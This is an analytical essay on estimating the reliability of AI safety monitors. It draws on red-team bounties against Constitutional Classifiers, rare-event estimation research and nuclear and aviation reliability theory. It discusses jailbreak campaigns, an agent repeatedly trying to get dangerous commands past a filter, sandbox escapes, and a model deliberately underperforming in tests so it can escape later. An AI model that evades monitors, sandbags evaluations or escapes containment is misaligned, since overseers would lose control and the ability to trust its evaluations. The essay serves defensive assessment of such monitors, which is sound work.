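Most of the public data come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. The largest published tests involve monitors that stop chatbots from helping users with weapons. The attackers were people seeking forbidden answers, so the results are only a rough guide to how a command filter would perform against an AI agent.

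### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that Anthropic built for its Claude chatbots. In the original design, one model checks the user's messages, another checks Claude's answers, and either can block the exchange. A jailbreak is an input that gets past such safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on all or most of a set of forbidden questions.

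Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests by outsiders. In one, a two-month bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and this overblocking may have made it harder to jailbreak than a usable version would be.

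In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get the system to answer eight questions. The system held for five days. Over the next two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty has a 44% chance of finding none, so this result doesn't show that the system in the challenge was weaker than the prototype. Participants also had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack.

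Anthropic also ran 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts against an improved version. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. The 4.4% is a success rate per prompt for one mix of prompts, so it isn't comparable with the finding of one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats.

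*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems, again with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Live queries refused |
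|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but that rate is based on only one find in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. If its true rate were the same as the first system's, it would still have had a 15% chance of getting at most one of the two systems' 14 combined finds. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which overstates the evidence. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between tests.

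The last column gives an upper limit on false alarms, since some of the refused queries were presumably harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a command filter that checks a million harmless commands a day would raise 500 false alarms a day. Developers who can't review that many may make the filter less strict, and the miss rate measured in the test would then no longer apply.

The table also shows that only five of the 21 high-risk attacks worked on all eight questions. Counting only universal jailbreaks can understate the risk, because an attacker who wants one particular answer may need only a narrower attack.

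Two monitors can also miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate classifiers with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the chatbot's internal state. The scores of two separate classifiers were more strongly correlated than those of a probe and a separate classifier. Combining a probe with a separate classifier also let fewer known jailbreaks through than combining two separate classifiers.

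### What a clean record bounds

None of the 569,000 attempts in the bounty for the third system produced a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the chance that an attempt produces one is below about 5 in a million, with 95% confidence. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

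The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the attempts were independent and that the participants were a random sample of future attackers. Participants learned from each blocked attempt and tried variations on the same idea, and future attackers may have more skill, more time or better tools.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, deals with the first problem by treating a whole campaign as one trial, so an expert who tries a hundred inputs, each based on the results of the last, has run one trial. If each of the 183 people in the two-month bounty counts as one trial, the upper bound on the chance of success is 3/183, or 1.6% per person. The public challenge was consistent with this bound, since one participant in 339 (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. But the bound is weak, because it allows up to an 80% chance that at least one of a hundred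 similar attackers would succeed, and it doesn't cover attackers who are better than the participants.

Fixed sets of test prompts have a milder form of the same problem, because many of the prompts share a template. If each template has m prompts and the correlation between their results is ρ, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

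Kaur also gives a formula for how much a failed campaign should change one's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign would succeed against an unsafe monitor and q₀ the chance that it would succeed against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the monitor is unsafe are multiplied by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If a red team has a 90% chance of beating an unsafe monitor (q₁) and a 10% chance of beating an acceptable one (q₀), one failed campaign divides the odds that the monitor is unsafe by nine. If an unsafe monitor missed 0.1% of a fixed set of prompts and an acceptable one missed 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 results without a miss. But if the red team would also beat an acceptable monitor 85% of the time, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a red team informative.

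Developers can measure q₁ by giving the red team a deliberately weakened monitor and recording how often the team succeeds. The March search of Lean's kernel lacked this measurement, so nobody knew how likely the search was to find a flaw. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build comparable reference models but that almost none publish the resulting rate.

### How much searching it takes

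The time spent in these tests depended heavily on who was searching. Participants averaged 16 hours in the two-month bounty and 11 hours in the public challenge. In the later tests, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the first system took an average of 27 hours, and the one that did so on the second system took 100 hours. Most participants in the two earlier tests probably stopped long before they could expect to succeed.

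Specialists can be much faster. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time his team at the AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The bounties covered different systems and requests, so skill doesn't explain the whole gap between 6 hours and 3,700. Still, a total that comes mostly from casual participants is a poor estimate of the time a specialist or a capable AI system would need.

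Cost can be a better measure than hours when automated tools do much of the searching. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Like an unclaimed bounty, that figure is a lower bound on the cost for one set of methods.

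The red-teamers could fail thousands of times without consequences, but an AI agent may not be able to keep trying, because developers can shut it down as soon as the monitor blocks something dangerous. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of dangerous commands. If the first blocked command ends the run, the agent has a 1% chance of getting one through. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that 90 independent attempts would raise that chance to about 60%. Limiting attempts doesn't help if the agent can practise on a copy of the monitor.

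The 60% also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If one dangerous task in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the others have none, the average is still 1%, but after 90 attempts at each task the agent succeeds at only about 10% of the tasks. The average miss rate therefore isn't enough to predict the result of many attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) represents such differences in the chance of success with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

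### Estimating rates too small to observe

Ordinary sampling requires many samples when failures are rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the number needed for a rate of one in 100,000 at around a million. It also points out that a widely used model may show a one-in-a-million behaviour thousands of times a day.

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by drawing more of the inputs likely to cause failures, then correcting for the oversampling. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose one command in a million is of an unusual kind, and a monitor misses 20% of those. A tester using ordinary sampling would need about five million commands to find one miss. A tester who makes half of the commands unusual would expect 100 misses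 in 1,000 commands. Each miss counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million, so the estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or 2 in 10 million, which matches the true rate. But the tester has to know which kind of command to oversample.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with one that needs no examples of failure. In very small language models with one, two or four layers, they estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). The true rates, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

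The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal states or output scores. In the better version, Wu and Hilton split each recorded internal state into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it could work when nobody can find a failing input. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output of a cryptographic hash function, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input would do so.

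Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the same small models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. The extrapolation method tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities, gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. The extrapolation method scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety test of a monitor probably would.

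None of this work gives a usable miss rate for a large monitor. It covers single tokens in tiny models, whereas an agent's attempt to get past a monitor may involve a long series of actions.

### Forecasts from the largest risks in a sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized models and asked how bad the worst of many future queries would be. They started from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that produces no failure in a test has this probability, so a test without failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing.

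They convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

If S is the share of queries with a higher score, log S is often close to a straight line among the highest scores:

log S = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. The score that one query in n will exceed is then

−(log n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor, where p is the probability for the most dangerous query. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in a hundred and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in a thousand, so −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

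Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

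These tests drew the sample and the later queries from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), has a similar limitation. It used importance sampling to estimate the risk of each of 7,725 queries, then forecast the worst risk in 70% of them from the other 30%. The forecasts were reliable, but the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. If the split was random, nearly every question appeared in both parts, so the test shows little about new kinds of question.

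Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found worse results on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated how likely the model was to begin its answer to the worst prompt with an offensive word. They show that this can happen when the sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of input, because a line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the rare ones. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were of this rare kind. A sample of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a later set of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

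They propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. A developer could try the same with a monitor, using how close each dangerous command came to passing as the risk score. But the monitor could learn to produce scores that suit the forecasting method without becoming any safer, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

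Deliberate attacks are the inputs most likely to be missing from a monitor's test sample. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates rare failures from a safeguard model's internal states and includes the share of adversarial users as an explicit setting. Suppose a monitor misses one in a million ordinary inputs and one in a hundred deliberate attacks. If 0.1% of a chatbot's users are attackers and everyone sends the same number of inputs, the overall miss rate is about 11 in a million. The share of attackers may change slowly among millions of users, but a single agent can switch from sending no attacks to sending only attacks. The miss rate would then be one in a hundred, about 900 times the chatbot's rate.

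## What reliability theory adds to the counts

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants also have to make claims about failures too rare to observe. They usually assume that demands arrive by chance. A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act, such as an overheating reactor or, for a command filter, a dangerous command. Most of their results fail when an adversary chooses the demands, but one that uses the probability of perfection still holds. This probability is the degree of belief that a program has no flaw of a stated kind.

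### How much failure-free testing it takes

The most critical systems in airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one machine. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same formula, which yields 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence.

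Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, came to a similar conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

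Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a tester should expect after a clean record. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If software runs for a billion hours of testing without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another billion without one. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

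Fixing flaws as they appear doesn't shorten the work enough. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to meet the most frequent failures first, so each later repair improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the flaws each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

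Time is less of an obstacle for a command filter, because three billion tests take 35 days at 1,000 commands a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts now matter more, such as whether the test equipment recognises every failure. To recognise every failure of a filter, somebody would have to know the right verdict on each of the three billion commands.

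The test inputs must also have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on this because one rare difference can be enough to make the test results misleading. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The operating record contains no such input, so it shows no failures, but the software stops doing its job whenever the combination occurs in a new setting. They add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could make the software fail almost continually.

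### Limits on what engineers may claim

Nuclear regulators limit the reliability that a plant's owner may claim for software. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a common position of eleven regulators and technical organisations, calls for "extreme caution" about any claim that a single system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. According to the document, supporting such a claim with 99% confidence takes about 50,000 tests without a failure. The tests must be independent and match real operating conditions, and the testers must be able to detect any failure.

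*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that British assessors commonly set the limit for any system at around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They do so because some doubts remain however good the evidence looks, such as whether the engineers understood what the system had to do. People often attribute such numbers to Littlewood and Strigini, who replied in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed limit and that it would be absurd to apply the same one to every system.

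Some plants need higher reliability than may be claimed for any single program. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had to fail less than once in ten million demands. It combines a computer-based system of about 100,000 lines of code with a much simpler hard-wired one, either of which can shut down the reactor. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together only once in a million, provided that their failures are independent.

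### Independently written programs that fail together

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, is an attempt to get that independence by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. One team's mistake does no harm if the other teams' programs handle the same input correctly.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether 27 independently written versions of one program failed independently. They ran the versions on a million inputs, and the average version failed on about one in 1,400. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence predicts, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Researchers who study multiversion programming disputed the experiment,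 but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed its conclusion.

The versions came from two universities. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes each version as extremely reliable, so poor programming alone does not explain the joint failures.

One explanation is that people make similar mistakes. A second, which reliability researchers developed into mathematical models, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ_A be the chance that a program from team A fails on a particular input, and θ_B the same for team B. Both vary from input to input. If their averages are p_A and p_B, then

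P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail together on one input in a million, but the true rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. The covariance between their failures accounts for almost all of that rate. Flaws also vary in how hard they are to find, so two teams searching for them tend to find the same ones, which makes capture-recapture estimates of the total too low.

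The teams in this example wrote their programs separately, but the programs' failures are still dependent, because a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard. If the teams use different methods, they may find different inputs hard, which reduces the covariance and could make it negative. But measuring the covariance for a particular pair of programs is about as difficult as measuring how often they fail together.

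Butler and Finelli show that testing programs together without seeing a joint failure can be misleading. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the programs fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in ten billion per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

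The nuclear regulators therefore refuse to let a plant claim a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands by combining four systems that each fail once in ten. They prefer systems that do different things, such as one that reacts to temperature and another that reacts to pressure.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in N-version programming because language models have made extra versions cheap to write. But versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people, so anyone who multiplies their failure rates should first test for shared mistakes. Even unrelated mistakes don't protect against a deliberate search, since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two checkers by exploiting a different bug in each.

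### Starting from a belief in perfection

Conservative Bayesian inference is another way to deal with the limits of testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that an assessor states only the beliefs for which there is strong evidence, and the method fills in the rest in whatever way gives the worst result. The completed set is called the least favourable prior, where a prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing the test results.

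Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect, meaning its failure rate is zero, but has no view about how often it would fail otherwise. The program then handles 1,000 demands without failing.

Start by putting the whole of the remaining 10% on a single failure rate, p. A program with that rate would have passed the test with probability (1 − p)^1000, while a perfect one would have passed for certain. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure rate after the test is

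0.1 × p × (1 − p)^1000 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)^1000)

Then look for the value of p that makes this as large as possible:

| Failure rate if imperfect (p) | Chance of 1,000 clean demands | Expected failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.01 |

A program that fails once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed the test, and one that fails once in a million does little damage. The worst case is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is high enough to matter but still gives the program a fair chance of passing. Spreading the 10% over several rates can't give a worse result than putting it all on this one. The expected failure rate is therefore at most about 4 in 100,000, whatever the assessor's unstated beliefs were.

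Most of that result comes from the 90% belief in perfection. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would expect about 100 failures in 100,000 demands after the same test, 25 times as many. If an assessor states no belief at all, the method supports no claim, because the least favourable prior can put all its probability on a very high failure rate, which no clean record can then change. With a 50% belief in perfection the worst case is 28 failures in 100,000 demands, and with 99% it is 0.4, so raising the belief from 90% to 99% lowers the worst case about as much as ten times the testing would.

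The belief in perfection matters even more over a long period, because even a small failure rate eventually produces a failure. After the 1,000 clean demands, the assessor who was 90% sure the program was perfect can put the chance of no failure in the next million demands at 90% or slightly more. The person who thought every rate equally likely would put it at 0.1%.

The method is conservative about the assessor's beliefs but not about the demands, which it treats as independent draws from one source. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from this assumption can change the result considerably. If an agent picks the one input in a trillion that fails, the figure of 4 in 100,000 no longer applies. The original 90% still applies, because a program with no flaws has no such input.

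### Where the 90% could come from

One possible source is the record of the method that produced the program. Littlewood and Strigini use an old rule for this. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight give a 90% belief, and a 99% belief would take 98 out of 98. The past programs must be similar to the new one, though, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

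Successes are also hard to count, because people can find a flaw in a program but can't observe that it has none. In the spring of 2026, an assessor might have counted Lean's official kernel as a success, but by September its developers had fixed eight soundness bugs in it.

A formal proof is better evidence, since it covers every input at once. But in their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also point out that careful design and proof are meant to remove flaws altogether. Such work is therefore evidence for perfection, and not directly for any particular small failure rate.

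Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of imperfection for very simple, thoroughly verified software could credibly be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. The record of proof checkers makes confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure hard to justify, although the kernels with known bugs had not themselves been proved consistent.

Flaw densities offer a rough check on claims that a program has no flaws. In the Poisson model, a 90% chance of no flaws requires an expected number of flaws of at most 0.105. A program with the flaw density of OpenBSD 2.4 reaches that limit at about 3,200 lines, and one with the density that a year of AI searches revealed in curl reaches it at about 320 lines. A developer who claims 90% for a much larger program needs a specific reason, such as a proof, to think it has fewer flaws per line than OpenBSD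 2.4 or curl.

### One tested checker and one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby combine a second checker with a probability of perfection. Checker A is complicated and certainly has flaws, but tests show that it fails on only a small share of demands, p_A. Checker B is so simple that it may have no flaws, and p_B is the probability that it has some. Either checker alone can stop a disaster. Sizewell B's computer-based and hard-wired systems were the model for this arrangement.

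A disaster happens only if both checkers fail. A perfect B never fails, so a disaster requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. They then need to estimate only the probability that A fails on a given demand and B is imperfect.

Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about the program and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on a demand that arrives by chance. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

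P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound doesn't require measuring the covariance between their failures, because whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on the input. The covariance would matter for two ordinary checkers, since both may fail on the same hard inputs.

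In practice, an assessor who finds a mistake in A may also begin to doubt B, perhaps because the same people misunderstood what both had to do. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that some shared fault defeats both checkers:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, a figure taken from the regulators' limits. With the numbers above, the bound doubles to 2 in 100,000, and improving either checker could at most halve it.

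The same reasoning applies when A is a working system that fails at some rate per hour and B is a monitor that watches it and raises an alarm. Lowering the chance that the monitor is imperfect lowers the rate of undetected failures in proportion.

A monitor that implements its rule perfectly can still fail if the rule is wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a rule matches the danger it stands for varies from case to case, so engineers should measure it as a failure rate and not include it in the probability of perfection. A command filter's list of forbidden commands has the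 same weakness.

### An adversary who always defeats the first checker

Suppose a trained filter misses 1% of dangerous commands, and the sandbox behind it has a 5% chance of containing a hole. If the two share no faults and dangerous commands come up only by accident, the chance that a given command gets past both is at most 1% × 5%, or 0.05%.

Now suppose the agent has learned to get any command past the filter. Then p_A is 1, and the bound becomes p_B, or 5%. The filter is now worthless, but the probability is still meaningful because the agent's choice of commands doesn't affect whether a finished sandbox has a hole.

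This weaker bound also needs fewer assumptions. An agent that knows about a hole in the sandbox has a reason to attack the filter, so the filter's failures are no longer independent of whether the sandbox has a hole. Multiplying 1% by 5% would therefore be a mistake, even if the agent beat the filter only sometimes. But the agent can get past both checkers only if the sandbox has a hole, so the chance of it getting past both is at most 5%.

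The 5% covers all of the agent's attempts together, because every command meets the same sandbox.

In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the result to a second checker that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure rate is very small. This is useful for a reactor, where a fault that matters once in a billion demands may never matter. In AI oversight, a very small failure rate is not a substitute for perfection, because an agent that can search for the fault may need only one attempt.

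Shared faults also become more important. Littlewood and Rushby's figure of 1 in 100,000 for C is meant for reactors and similar systems, whose engineers spend years looking for such faults. An AI developer could hardly defend that figure for a sandbox, where one connection left open can bypass both checkers. If the chance of such a fault is 3%, the bound rises from 5% to about 8%. Only a better sandbox or fewer shared faults would lower the bound. More testing of the filter would not, since the filter's miss rate no longer appears in the formula.

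## Whether an adversary rules out probability estimates

Worst-case reasoning means designing a system as if every flaw that could exist does exist and the adversary will use it. Some people hold that this is the only sound approach against an intelligent adversary, so a developer's estimate that a sandbox has a 5% chance of having a hole is meaningless. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) quotes a similarly strict definition by the computer scientist F. B. Schneider, which requires a secure system to withstand every possible attack, including attacks its defenders don't know about.

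Five different arguments favour assuming the worst, and they need different answers.

### The adversary chooses the inputs

Many published failure rates are averages over inputs, so they don't give the chance of success for an agent that knows which input fails. Let W be 1 if at least one input gets past the filter and 0 if none does. A developer who hasn't found such an input doesn't know the value of W, and P(W = 1) expresses that uncertainty. This probability still applies against an adversary because W covers every input the adversary could choose. Littlewood and Rushby's two-checker bound holds against an adversary for the same reason.

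The adversary may be able to choose the program as well as the input. If an agent can reach 20 different sandboxes, each with an independent 5% chance of a hole, the chance that at least one has a hole is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A company that runs many kinds of sandbox should therefore estimate the chance that any of them has a hole. If the agent helped write a sandbox, an estimate based on accidental flaws doesn't apply, because the agent could have put a hole there on purpose.

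### The adversary may be more skilled than anyone in the data

Flaw counts, bounties and red-team tests record what people and earlier models have found. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a model is better at this than all the people and models behind the data, the data understate what it can do by an unknown amount. The surge in discoveries when AI searches began shows that the error can be large.

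The two specialists who bet on whether a false Lean proof would appear disagree about whether an adversary rules out probability estimates. The one who expects such a proof argues that nobody can guarantee security, because an attack may exploit the physics of a computer chip and break an assumption behind every proof on that chip. The other replies that a more capable model has no more places to hide a trick. Lean has a limited number of parts, people understand almost all of them, and a suspicious expert can examine the finished proof as plain data that can't run code.

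The second specialist's reply applies beyond Lean. An adversary's skill affects whether it can exploit a flaw and whether it finds one, but not whether a finished program contains one. The chance that a flaw exists is therefore an upper limit on any adversary's chance of a successful attack. This limit is high for most code because it has to include flaws that nobody has found yet. For a 5,000-line monitor, it is 15% at the flaw density of OpenBSD 2.4 and 81% at the density that a year of AI searches revealed in curl.

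Developers can get an estimate below the ceiling by having their most capable model attack the monitor, instead of relying on records of flaws people have found. The result may not hold for the next model, and a model may deliberately do badly in the test if that would help it escape later.

### One flaw can defeat every copy

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos describe a paper in which Dan Geer and others argued that Microsoft's dominance in operating systems put everyone at risk at once, because their machines shared the same flaws. If AI companies all use the same monitor, one flaw could let an attacker defeat every copy on the same day.

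Suppose a company has ten data centres, and any sandbox design has a 5% chance of a hole the agent can use. If all ten centres use the same design, there is a 5% chance that all fail and a 95% chance that none does. If they use ten designs with independent flaws, the chance that all fail is about one in ten trillion, but the chance that at least one fails is 40%. The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both cases.

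The better arrangement depends on how much damage escapes would do. If ten simultaneous escapes would be far worse than ten separate ones, the company should vary its designs. If a single escape is already a disaster, the shared design is eight times safer. The two arrangements look the same under worst-case reasoning, which assumes every sandbox fails in both.

The possibility that all copies of a system fail in the same way is a reason to estimate the chance of such a failure, and to be careful about what counts as evidence. A thousand copies of a sandbox that run for a year without an escape are not a thousand independent successes, because they all share one design.

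### Nobody can observe that a system is secure

One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because it may still have unknown flaws. Herley's paper starts from this asymmetry. One could conclude from it that evidence never justifies a low probability of a flaw.

But Herley uses the asymmetry mainly to criticize worst-case claims. The claim "A monitor without a second checker will be defeated" gives no date, so no number of years without a defeat can refute it. Herley reports using a six-character lower-case password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble. Anyone who calls that password insecure can still reply that the break-in hasn't happened yet.

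Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. Lifeboats, for example, make no difference to passengers' experience until a ship sinks. Stating these conditions matters most when there are several layers of defence. As long as a command filter blocks everything dangerous, the records can't show whether the sandbox behind it works. But developers can switch the filter off and run dangerous commands in the sandbox to test the claim "If the filter misses a dangerous command, the sandbox contains it."

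Probability estimates can also be tested, though only across many cases. A single escape doesn't refute an estimate of 5%. But suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent sandboxes a 5% chance of failing within a year, and 20 of them fail. If the estimates were right, the chance of 20 or more failures would be less than one in a million. Collecting a record like that for AI sandboxes would take years, and the record would miss any escape that nobody noticed.

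*Guarantees in Security* (2024) responds to the asymmetry differently. It suggests that security claims should develop through refutations, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos said science and mathematics do. A sandbox's developers would state what it should withstand and revise that claim whenever somebody finds a counterexample, without having to show that the sandbox is secure. People revised their view of Lean's kernel in much the same way between March and July 2026. This is a good way to improve a claim, but it doesn't give an estimate of how soon the next counterexample will come, and for a sandbox the next one could be a real escape.

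### Anderson's attacker and defender

The last argument for assuming the worst is that the attacker has better odds than the defender. The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, made this argument with numbers in 2001. Suppose a large operating system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find

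1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 flaw

A defender with ten million hours has 10,000 times the attacker's resources and can expect to find 10,000 flaws, or 1% of the total. The defender therefore has only about a 1% chance of having found and fixed the attacker's flaw. Anderson's text gives 100,000 flaws and 10%, but these don't follow from the other figures in the example, and correcting them makes the argument stronger.

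In general, let M be the number of flaws, T the average time to find each one, a the attacker's hours and d the defender's. If the defender searches first and fixes everything found, then for small a/T

flaws the attacker can expect to find = M × (a/T) × exp(−d/T)

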